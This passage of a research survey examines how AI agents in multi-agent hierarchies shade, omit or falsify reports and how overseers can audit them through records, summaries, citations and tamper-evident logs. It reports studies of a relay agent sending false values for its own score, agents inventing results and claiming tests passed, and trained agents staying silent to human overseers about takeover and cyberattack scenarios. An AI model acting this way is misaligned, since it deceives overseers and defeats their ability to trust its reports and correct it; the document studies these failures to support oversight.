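The relay agent's instructions rewarded sending false values and gave no value to accurate reports. The two agents together still explored the best two squares in that round, so the false values did not hurt the team and gained the relay agent a point. The relay agent also misled a colleague, not its superior, so the test shows that an agent will exploit its position as a relay when it has a private score, but not that it will flatter whoever is above it. In the payments review, a builder could create the same incentive by scoring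 each coordinator on how well its own part of the system does.

### Silence toward human overseers

An agent can keep a superior uninformed without writing anything false. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as a whole organization, with a "CEO" agent that can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents are copies of one model, and training rewards them only for the organization's shared result.

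The researchers tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of training, on three ethical problems. In the first, the agents could take control away from a human committee. In the second, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, and in the third, they had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report. The agents behaved well in one respect throughout. None took control or carried out the attack, and at least 99 percent of those asked to sign the report refused. But they became less likely to tell a human about the problem:

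| Scenario | Reported it at step 50 | Lowest rate | Reported it at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from humans | 100% of runs | 7% or less | 7% or less |
| Joining a cyberattack | 77% of runs | 0% | 0% |
| Signing a falsified safety report | 68% of agents | 36% | 53% |

The third rate fell and then recovered, and its net change wasn't statistically significant. The other two stayed low. (In the cyberattack scenario, the researchers used a different model for the agents applying the pressure in the last three tests, so those results aren't fully comparable.)

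In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97 to 100 percent of runs up to step 180, but almost none did so by then, so the silence mostly wasn't due to ignorance. The share of runs in which an agent considered an alert dropped only at step 200, to 70 percent. An overseer who hears nothing from such an organization can't tell whether there was no problem or the agents dealt with it among themselves.

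Zarov and colleagues call this insularity. They hypothesize that it arises because the agents were never rewarded for reporting to anyone outside, but they haven't tested this, and they studied only one fairly small model. They plan to run a comparison with the same training plus a reward for outside reports, which would be much more informative. Their result differs from the 1972 experiment, in which people spoke freely to a neutral third party. An independent channel for reporting problems may help less with agents than with people, unless training or instructions give agents a reason to use it.

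### Whether "deception" is the right word

The word "deception" fits some of these cases well. The relay agent had the true values and sent false ones that favored its own score. In the paired tasks, the agents had the facts, and what they wrote changed with the incentives. Most people would call either of these deception in a human employee. Guo and colleagues add that the agents misrepresented what they had done as well as the answer, and an agent that invents a file and then cites it has done more than make a mistake.

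But their formal definition doesn't require any of this. A worker that misread an error message and sincerely reported success would also count, because its report implies a success that its record contradicts. So would the coding agent that wrote "All tests pass" after only searching through the test files, whatever its reason. Guo and colleagues say the behavior can arise without an intent to deceive, and they suggest two causes. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and a failed tool often produces only a line of text that an agent can treat as a minor problem. The large effect of the answer format supports this view, since a wish to deceive shouldn't depend much on whether the question is multiple choice.

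"Shading" is a more useful term than "deception" for most reports, because one can test for it without knowing what an agent intends. "Deception" fits best when the record also shows that the agent had the correct information and contradicted it. By that standard, the relay agent and many of the agents in the paired tasks deceived, but the agents that stayed silent about the cyberattack did not.

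An invented dose is equally dangerous to the person who reads it whether the agent meant to mislead or had only learned to fill in blanks, so the choice of word shouldn't make the problem seem smaller.

### Human motives and training rewards

AI agents aren't paid or promoted, but training plays a role similar to promotion by strengthening whatever behavior scored highly. If the scorer sees only the report, a convincing account of success is rewarded as much as a real success, as it might be for an ambitious manager.

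Suppose an agent can't complete a task. In training, it gets a reward of 1 if it appears to have succeeded, r if it honestly reports the failure, and −c if a check catches it in a false report. If checks catch a share q of false reports, a false report earns (1 − q) − qc on average. It pays better than honesty when

q < (1 − r) / (1 + c)

If admitting failure earns no reward and getting caught lying carries no penalty (r and c are both zero), lying is the better strategy unless the checks catch every lie. If the reward is 0.5 and the penalty is 1, honesty is better once the checks catch just over a quarter of false reports. But with a reward of 0.5 for admitting failure, an agent with less than an even chance of finishing a task does better by giving up at once.

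Other human motives have weaker counterparts or none. According to Head and colleagues, a 1975 review by Tesser and Rosen listed six possible reasons for withholding bad news:

- guilt at being the one to bring it
- fear that the recipient will think badly of the messenger
- having to change one's own mood to deliver it
- not wanting to put the recipient in a bad mood
- wanting to say only what the recipient wants to hear
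- a sense of what is appropriate to say

The fifth has the clearest counterpart in AI agents, since developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer a pleasant answer to an accurate one. Fear of a bad evaluation also has a counterpart if the evaluation affects the agent's reward. Models also learn from a great deal of text by people who feel guilt and dread awkward conversations, and may reproduce their tact without sharing those feelings.

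That could also explain why threats have any effect. An agent warned that it may be replaced normally loses nothing by missing the deadline, yet the warning still made its reports less accurate. It may be imitating how people write under pressure, or it may have learned in training that such wording goes with tasks where apparent success earns a reward. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the experiments so far.

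Training can discourage agents from messaging an outside inspector even if they have nothing like the conserver's wish to avoid trouble. Avalon-M1's agents trained under a time limit, and such a message would have used some of that time and earned no reward.

Trust, which mattered so much to the managers in Read's and O'Reilly's studies, has a less clear counterpart among AI agents. A manager learns over years whether a superior punishes people for bad news. A worker agent that starts each task afresh has no such history with its coordinator. It has only its instructions and what its training rewarded. This could make the problem easier to fix than it is in a company, because a builder can change both for every worker at once. But if a model learned in training to shade its reports, all 25 workers in the payments review may shade them in the same direction.

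## What a supervisor can detect

If all 25 workers shade their reports in the same direction, the reports will agree with one another, and the lead agent will have little reason to doubt them. What a supervisor can catch then depends on how far it can see past the reports. The table compares four levels of access:

| What the supervisor has | Losses it can catch | Losses it can miss |
|---|---|---|
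| The report alone | Contradictions, unsupported claims, blanks in a required form | Omissions that leave no gap, distortions that sound plausible |
| The report and follow-up questions | Omissions that someone thinks to ask about | Omissions that nobody thinks to ask about, false answers |
| The full record, read by a person | In principle, any difference between report and record | Whatever the person skips or misreads |
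| The full record, read by a model | The same, at much lower cost | Errors that look plausible in a long record |

No level of access reveals something that never entered the record, such as a test result that the harness cut off.

### The report alone

A supervisor can detect some problems from the reports alone. If a worker writes that it ran 40 tests but gives results for only 38, two results are missing. The supervisor can also question any claim that names no test or source. By comparing reports, it may notice inconsistencies, such as one worker describing amounts with two decimal places and another describing them with three.

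An omission usually leaves no such trace. Suppose the lead agent writes the same page about two payments systems, one sound and one with the refund fault. An overseer can't distinguish them by any rule for choosing which pages to challenge. If the overseer challenges a tenth of such pages, they will catch a tenth of the faulty systems and wrongly challenge a tenth of the sound ones.

A supervisor can learn more from many reports together than from a single report. If earlier reviews of similar systems reported an average of five unexplained faults, and such faults are independent, only about 0.7 percent of reviews (e^(−5)) should report none. Several reviews in a row with no unexplained faults would therefore suggest that faults are being lost in reporting, unless the systems have improved, but wouldn't show which faults.

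People also judge reports by signs that have little to do with completeness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which readers took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In another of the cited studies, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This is risky because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports drift toward the plan when the work departs from it. A developer who sees that the report matches the plan may therefore learn very little about the work.

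### Why a good outcome is a poor test of reporting

The overseer eventually learns whether the release went well and may judge the reports by that outcome. Suppose one payments system in 20 has a serious fault, and the lead agent writes "ready for release" every time. It will be right 95 percent of the time, although its reports provide no information about which systems are faulty.

Scores for task success can also penalize good reporting. An agent that can't open a file and says so fails the task, while an agent that invents an answer may happen to be right. Good work can also come with a poor report. In the CtxGap tasks where the code passed hidden tests, the reports still left out much of what the agent had found.

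A bad outcome is more informative, but it doesn't show where the finding was lost. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about agent records in general, where a pass or fail doesn't identify the faulty step. If customers complain about refunds, perhaps no worker tested a change of currency, a worker left the failures out of its report, a coordinator dropped them, or the overseer read about them and released the system anyway. Each of these needs a different remedy.

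### Asking follow-up questions

Asking the agent a question can recover an omitted fact because the agent often still has it, as the agents in CtxGap did. But CtxGap could draw its questions from the record, while an overseer who reads "payments passed" has only the report to work from.

The value of an answer also depends on which agent gives it. If the overseer asks the lead agent whether any refunds failed, the lead agent can check the coordinators' reports, find nothing and honestly answer no. This adds no evidence, because the lead agent wrote its page from the same reports, but the overseer could mistake it for a second confirmation. A better answer would be "none of the reports I received mentions a failed refund", so that the overseer knows to ask further down. The question has to reach the worker while it is still running with its history intact. Otherwise, someone has to search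 the worker's record.

Standing questions require less foresight. A coordinator could ask every worker which tests failed, under what conditions, and which attempted fixes or approaches didn't work. If 25 workers each answered in 100 tokens, the answers would total 2,500 tokens. Five coordinators could easily read that much between them, but it is five times the length of the overseer's page, so they would still have to choose what to pass on.

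Asking questions is less effective when an agent misreports. The agent that reported a dose of blood thinner after its log had recorded "Dose found: None" might well repeat the dose if someone asked about it, so the supervisor needs the log to catch the error.

### A person reading the record

A person with the full record can compare every statement in a report with the evidence for it, which exposes both omissions and distortions. The main obstacle is time, since the 1.5 million tokens in the payments review come to about 1.1 million words, or 75 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Watching the work scroll past in a terminal is not a full substitute, because CtxGap's readers learned less from that than from the full record.

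Understanding a record takes longer than reading it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured the effort when they built Who&When, a set of 184 records of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts had to name the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

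The experts spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per record, although more than two thirds of the records had ten steps or fewer. When an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the sites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were still unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels and had to settle those by discussion.

People also agree less about long records. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three annotators mark the critical error in each of 486 failed runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.91 for a set of runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120 steps. The two sets also differ in subject, so length may not fully explain the gap.

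The rule of counting only the earliest decisive error can also hide a later one. Suppose the refund worker reports "2 of 40" without mentioning the change of currency, and the coordinator then drops the failures as minor. A fuller report from the worker would probably have saved the finding, so under the rule the error is the worker's. But the coordinator could also have saved it by opening the test log. If a builder fixes only the worker's step, the coordinator will still tend to drop failures as minor without checking the log.

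### The overseer's attention

Even a person with enough time may not stay alert. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them.

People tend to accept a system's suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which is called automation bias. They also agree with a recommendation more often if they see it before forming their own view. People who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. An overseer who has read fifty uneventful pages about payments will probably read the next one faster, even if it contains a problem.

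The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the work they cite ranges from controlled studies of automation to developers' personal accounts of boredom. One study they cite followed the skills of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. Little of this work deals with people who read reports from a hierarchy of agents, so it can't show how many omissions such a person would miss. But it gives reason to doubt that an overseer will read the hundredth report as carefully as the first.

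They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan, which is harder to follow. This is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

More worryingly, agents might adapt to tired overseers. If developers count approvals as successes and train on them, agents could learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but haven't measured it. It does fit the earlier comparison of rewards. Honesty earned the higher reward there only if checks caught enough false reports, and a tired overseer catches fewer.

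Some of their proposed remedies would help especially with omissions. Overseers could record their own view before they see the agent's. Someone who has written down "refunds in another currency" as a likely weak point will notice that the page doesn't mention them and have a reason to ask. An organization can also track whether people are spending less time on each review while approving just as many. This pattern would be an early sign of fatigue, but tracking it is workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data for other purposes. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, even when those systems work.

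### A model reading the record

Having a model read 25 records costs far less than paying a person for 75 hours of work. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models could do the experts' job on Who&When. GPT-4o read each record in one of three ways and named the agent and step it judged responsible for the failure. The table gives the results when GPT-4o wasn't given the correct answer to the original task, which is closer to an overseer's situation. 126 of the records came from teams that a program had assembled for each task, and 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

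| How GPT-4o read the record | Right agent, assembled teams | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, assembled teams | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, for comparison | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step, stopping at the first error | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the error | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

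GPT-4o named the right agent about half the time when it read the whole record at once. It was very poor at finding the right step, and every method did worse than guessing on the assembled teams. Accuracy also fell as records got longer. All three methods almost never found the exact step in Magentic-One records of 93 to 130 steps. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not consistently do better.

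When GPT-4o read each record all at once, it came within five steps of the error in 43 percent of the Magentic-One records, which would at least tell an auditor where to start. It was also more reliable across many records than on any single one, and all three methods correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. A company might therefore use a weak reviewer to find out which coordinator loses the most information over a hundred projects, even if it doesn't trust the reviewer's verdict on any one of them.

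*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an unmodified language model read the record and collects the model's internal states at each step. A second, smaller network, trained on 1,044 successful and 1,496 failed runs, then ranks the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause of the failure. ReCast beat the strongest earlier method by 5.65 percentage points on Who&When's assembled teams and 9.19 on Magentic-One. Unlike LProp, it uses only the internal states of the model that reads the record, so an auditor could apply it to agents built on closed models.

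Jin and colleagues also help explain why the task is so hard. A root cause may look plausible when it happens, because its consequences appear only several steps later. When the researchers compared standard numerical representations of the steps, the root cause looked much like the steps around it.

Researchers have since built larger benchmarks. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested its system on 1,750 multi-agent records from one of them, Who&When Pro, and excluded the single-agent records because scores on those were already close to the maximum. But high scores may exaggerate what reviewers can do. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found cues in Who&When Pro that could help a model pick the labelled step without checking the steps against one another. On another benchmark, the mix of failure types determined which methods ranked highest.

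Most of these records also don't show what was in each agent's context when it wrote. A reviewer needs that information to tell whether a coordinator dropped the refund failures or never received them. The TraceElephant benchmark, introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), includes the context that each agent saw at every step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The latter study discarded the extra material so that the records would have the same form as those in Who&When.

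A model may also do worse than these scores suggest when it doesn't know whether there is a problem to find. In these benchmarks, every run failed, and the reviewer has to explain a failure it knows about. A reviewer of the payments records doesn't know whether a finding was lost, and an omission may cause no visible failure until long after the release.

A specific question makes the job much easier. Model readers in CtxGap scored over 90 percent when they had the full record and a question about one fact in it. That score isn't directly comparable with the Who&When results, because the models and tasks were different. But it suggests asking a reviewer to list every failed test in the log and check whether the report mentions each one, instead of asking only whether anything looks wrong. A person should also check some of the verdicts, because the model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich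 used accepted far more of the agents' claims than their human reader did.

### Monitoring through summaries

Records are often too long or too numerous for even a model to read together, so the obvious solution is to summarize them first. Anthropic did this to monitor for misuse when it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a system with the same structure as the hierarchies it might oversee.

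A model first condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one context window, and a model combines them into a report on one user's behavior. The report sorts possible harms into tiers and cites representative interactions, and people review the users who cause concern.

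The second layer can find things that no single interaction shows. A request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. The second layer can distinguish the two only by looking at the pattern across many requests. The models also flagged harms that nobody had listed for them, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

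Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared a sample of the first-layer summaries with the originals. They judged 96 percent accurate enough and 98 percent complete enough to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These scores are far better than the CtxGap reports' scores, but the summarizer had an easier task because it was told which decision its summary was for. The raters also gave an overall judgment and accepted summaries with minor gaps, whereas CtxGap asked about individual facts.

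A rate of 98 percent would still leave about six inadequate summaries among 300 interactions. That would hardly matter for detecting a click farm, which repeats the same behavior many times, but it could matter a great deal for detecting a single harmful request or one worker's two failed refund tests.

The second layer was harder to check. A reviewer first read the report on a user and opened the original interactions only if the report suggested a violation. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice, but this procedure is much better at finding false alarms than missed cases. If a report makes a harmful user look harmless, nobody opens the interactions, so the error isn't counted. To estimate how often that happens, reviewers would also have to read the original interactions behind reports that suggest no violation.

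An overseer who monitors agents through summaries therefore has the same problem as one who reads the agents' own reports. But a separate model writes the monitoring summaries from the original text, so a worker's bias toward favorable reporting doesn't shape them directly. The summaries can reveal a failure that a worker hid, if the summarizer treated failures as important and included that one.

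### Records that contain less reasoning

Everything so far assumes that the record contains the evidence, but that is becoming less true of the agents' reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected.

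One of these changes is that models need to write less down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

Both times are estimates of difficulty, and other estimates differ somewhat. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, used a wider range of tasks and put the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra solved so many tasks that the test could barely measure its limit. The post's authors had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

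The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text after their initial training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to a model's design also improve this ability. Stronger models are therefore likely to leave less of their reasoning in the record, even if nobody intends this.

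For many facts, this may not matter much. A test log still shows that two refunds failed, whatever the worker wrote about them. In CtxGap, readers who had the record without the agent's reasoning scored only 3.7 percentage points lower than those who had the full record. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for behavior that requires long reasoning or is hard to hide.

Without a worker's written reasoning, an auditor will find it harder to explain why a finding disappeared than to detect that it did. Suppose the refund worker sees the two failed tests, briefly considers the change of currency, decides that the test system is unreliable and moves on. If it writes that down, an auditor can see that it dismissed the failures in good faith and which assumption was wrong. If it doesn't, the record contains two failed tests followed by a report that omits them. The auditor can still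 detect the omission but can't tell from that record whether the worker misjudged the failures, overlooked them or left them out to please its coordinator.

Comparing a worker's report with the record won't reveal a missing finding if that finding existed only in the worker's reasoning. For example, a worker might infer a possible link between two results without testing it or writing it down. A builder can require workers to explain why they set a result aside, but workers write those explanations for their supervisor, so they can be incomplete or slanted like any other report.

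## Keeping the record and linking reports to it

To find out whether a report left out the refund failures, an auditor needs to compare it with a complete record that the reporting agent can't alter. The auditor also needs a link from each statement in the final report to its evidence.

### What an audit needs

The claim itself must also be specific enough to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things:

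- the policy or standard it refers to, and which version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for deciding

"Payments passed" specifies none of these. A checkable version would be "all 40 planned refund tests ran on version 3.2 this week and passed, according to the test server's log". One failed test in an authentic log contradicts that claim, even if half the log is missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that the log covers all 40 tests and that they all passed. If the log has gaps and shows no failures, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

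A gap in the log can hide the one entry that would contradict the claim, so something other than the worker should write it. In Zhao's teaching example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one email, and the mail gateway's log shows that it went out, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The auditor finds the violation by comparing logs that separate programs wrote.

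In the payments review, the test server and the harness could write the logs, and the harness should save each tool's output before shortening it. Each worker also needs its own identity in the log. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends identifiers that distinguish individual agents, even when they run on the same model. Without them, an auditor may know that one of the 25 workers omitted the failures but not which one.

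### Following the refund finding

A source link is a pointer from a statement in a report to the place in the record that supports it. For the refund finding, the links could work like this:

1. The test server logs all 40 tests, with the amounts, currencies and results. Tests 17 and 32 fail.
2. The worker writes "both refunds after a currency change failed; cause unknown". It links to the two failed tests and to the full list, because "both" is a claim about every test with a currency change.
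3. The coordinator writes "refunds fail after a currency change (2 of 2 tests)" and copies the worker's links.
4. The lead agent writes "one open fault: refunds after a currency change" and copies them again.
5. The overseer opens a link on the final page and reads the two log entries.

Copying the original links is safer than linking only to the report below. With report-to-report links, the overseer would have to follow three in a row. If each leads to the right place 90 percent of the time, all three do so only 73 percent of the time. The software can store the links outside the text so that they don't take up space on the page.

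Linking a report to the record is harder when the report combines findings than when it copies one. A coordinator that reports the mismatch in decimal places between the checkout and the refund service has to link to two workers' findings, because the mismatch can't be seen from either one alone. If the coordinator infers that the supplier's update will fix the refunds, no log entry contains that conclusion, so the coordinator can only link to the evidence for each step of its reasoning and mark the conclusion as an inference.

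Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, sort such errors in research agents into four types. In the payments review, they might look like this:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The coordinator blames a rounding error that no worker reported |
| Reliance on uncited input | The coordinator repeats a worker's statement that had no link |
| Uncited output | The coordinator reports the failures but drops the worker's links |
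| Insufficient citations | The coordinator combines two workers' findings but links to only one |

One agent in the study wrote that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, or about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income. The press release it cited supports the $1 billion but doesn't contain the percentage, which came from other documents.

Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source research systems on 20 questions. Of the statements that needed a citation, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 percent for MS-Agent and 7.1 percent for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model. Some of MS-Agent's final reports cited internal notes by codes that the agents could look up but readers could not.

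In AI-Q, the researchers traced 84.7 percent of the errors in the final reports to the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in only 30.9 percent of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8 percent for the agents that wrote the research notes. Many of those notes never reach the final report. The tracing method also starts at the top and stops at the first faulty agent, so it can attribute an error to the orchestrator even when a lower agent had made it too.

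Two simple changes to AI-Q each raised the share of supported statements from about 65 to 70 percent on a larger set of 50 questions. One gave the orchestrator raw extracts from the sources instead of research notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so chance may explain part of the gain.

### How often citations support their claims

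Wu and colleagues checked seven models in 2025 and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50 to 90 percent of responses, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

Dedicated research agents seemed to do better. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) measures whether the page behind each citation supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports the benchmark's scores on this measure as 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search. But the measure covers only claims that have a citation, whereas Hirsch and colleagues also counted statements that needed a citation and had none.

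*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that, among the leading models tested, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. The judge counted a fact as unsupported when it was uncertain. A reader who skims a linked page will therefore usually be reassured, whether or not the page supports the claim.

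More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are now outdated, and two are too few to establish a general rule. But if the pattern holds, citations are least reliable on the large jobs that builders use hierarchies for.

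A link to an exact quote is easier to check than a link to a whole page. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions and attach a word-for-word quote from medical guidelines to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98 percent of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1 percent. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3 percent.

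Most of these quotes supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 85.1 percent, so those sections usually contained the evidence. The refund worker could make the same mistake by quoting "test 17: failed", which shows that the test failed but not that it failed after a change of currency.

A citation also doesn't show where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) looked at claims that models made from memory even though they had been given source passages. In four small open models, 89 to 100 percent of these claims still carried a citation. A worker might likewise claim, based on its training, that currency conversion often causes rounding errors, and link to the test log, which doesn't mention rounding.

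### Why links don't reveal omissions

The usual score for citations is

citation recall = supported statements / statements that need support

Neither number accounts for findings that the report leaves out, so "Payments passed" could link to 38 tests that did pass and get a perfect score.

The score can even rise when an agent omits a finding. Suppose the final page has ten statements, and only the one about the refund failure has a broken link. The page's citation recall is 90 percent. If the lead agent deletes that statement, recall rises to 100 percent. Training agents on this score alone could therefore teach them to drop whatever is hard to support. Telling an orchestrator to use only cited information, as Hirsch and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. Overall report quality didn't fall in their test, but an overall score can't show whether a particular finding disappeared.

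To detect omissions, an auditor needs a different measure:

coverage = important findings the report conveys / important findings in the record

Somebody has to list the findings in the record before anyone can calculate this. Links can help, because a program could find every failed test in the test log and check whether any statement on the final page links to it. It would flag tests 17 and 32 as failures that nobody mentioned. The program can do this only for events it recognizes, such as failed tests, and a link shows that a report mentions a failure, not that it explains it.

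### Free text, fixed fields, files and raw records

Free text is the most flexible way to pass work upward. A worker can describe a problem that nobody anticipated, but it can also leave one out without leaving a visible gap. Fixed fields make some gaps visible:

| Field | The refund worker's entry |
|---|---|
| Failures | Tests 17 and 32, both after a currency change |
| Workarounds | None |
| Open questions | What caused the two failures |
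| Untested conditions | Currencies with three decimal places |

Reid and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a travel assistant that passes a contractor's request to a booking agent. When the request arrives as prose, the booking agent guesses the departure airport and books a flight from the wrong one, but when it arrives as a form with the airport left blank, the agent asks which airport to use. In a report on tests, a blank could mean that the worker found nothing or never looked, so the form should make the worker choose between "none found" and "not checked".

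Required fields also make links easier to check. Ma and colleagues had a model audit 100 records of agents' work. When it had to fill in a structured report, 80 of its 81 findings had citations that a program could match to a step in the record, compared with 42 of 87 when it wrote free text. Two other models also did well with the structured report, but a third had matching citations for only 21 of 28 findings. A match doesn't prove that the step supports the finding, but readers need one to check whether it does.

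But more fields don't guarantee a more accurate report. In the discount workflow, the customer received a false status in 9 of 30 ordinary runs and in 12 of 30 runs with a more detailed form. The difference could easily be chance, but the extra fields didn't solve the problem. The agents also contacted the person with authority least often when they had the detailed form, and Ma and colleagues suspect that filling in the fields took the place of checking. A field is also useful to the overseer only if every agent on the way up keeps it, and in a separate workflow for reviewing contracts, information about who had done the review reached the approval stage in only 9 of 240 runs.

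A worker can also save its results in a file and send its supervisor the address. The address uses a few of the supervisor's tokens, and no information is lost if the file doesn't change and somebody opens it. But the chemistry experiment showed that agents often leave such files unopened.

Agents can also mistake the existence of a file for evidence. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched four days for it, although people kept telling them there was no list. A label showing who had created the file, and from what, might have prevented this.

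*Handoff Debt* is the best direct comparison of these options, though it leaves out files. It covers 181 interruptions in 75 coding tasks. After each interruption, three successor models separately took over with each kind of handoff, for 2,172 runs in total. In this paper, a step is one action by the model or one tool output.

| What the successor received | Median first prompt in characters | Fewer steps than with code alone | Gain in tasks solved, in percentage points |
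|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 7,200 | – | – |
| Code and raw record | 87,000 | 57–59% | 6.1–14.9 |
| Code and free-form summary | 9,800 | 30–46% | 1.7–9.4 |
| Code and structured notes | 10,000 | 20–44% | 1.1–10.5 |

The raw record saved the most steps and led to the most solved tasks. It even cut the total tokens the successors read by half or more, because they spent less time rediscovering what the first agent had done. The notes achieved much of the saving in steps with fewer than 3,000 extra characters, but their effect on solved tasks was statistically clear for only one of the three successors. Structured notes weren't consistently better than free-form summaries.

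The handoff mattered most when the first agent had seen a test fail and tried to fix the problem. In those cases, one successor solved 19.4 percent of the tasks from the code alone and 38.7 percent with the raw record. Unexplained failures seem to be the hardest findings to reconstruct from the finished work.

The experiment can't show what a coordinator should receive, because the successors had to finish one task and could open the code and rerun the tests, whereas a coordinator has to judge five workers' results. Reading the raw records could improve the coordinator's summary, as it did in Liu's games, but only if the coordinator could handle their length.

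In the structured notes, a program filled in some fields from the log, including which files had changed and what the latest test showed, and the model wrote the rest, such as what remained uncertain. This split is especially useful for reporting. In the payments review, a program could fill in "40 tests run, 2 failed" and leave the worker to explain the circumstances, so the worker could still play down the failures but couldn't leave them out.

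### Log formats and tamper-evident logs

Standards for agents' logs are still drafts. According to Zhao, as of September 2026 a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for each log entry. They include the action an agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A log that met only this minimum could show that a worker ran a refund test but not which currencies it used. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, does recommend recording such details in its guidance.

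A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes one common design, in which each entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. If eₙ is the content of entry n, its hash is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

where H is the function that produces the fingerprint. Each hash depends on the one before, so anyone who edits or deletes an old entry breaks the chain from that point on.

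Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so the operator has to regularly send the latest hash somewhere the operator can't rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the related point that a log the operator controls can provide evidence of tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

A hash chain protects only entries that were logged. If the harness never logged test 17, the chain will still be intact. An auditor has to compare the log with another source, such as the test server's count of tests run, to find the gap.

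### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that supply or use these systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

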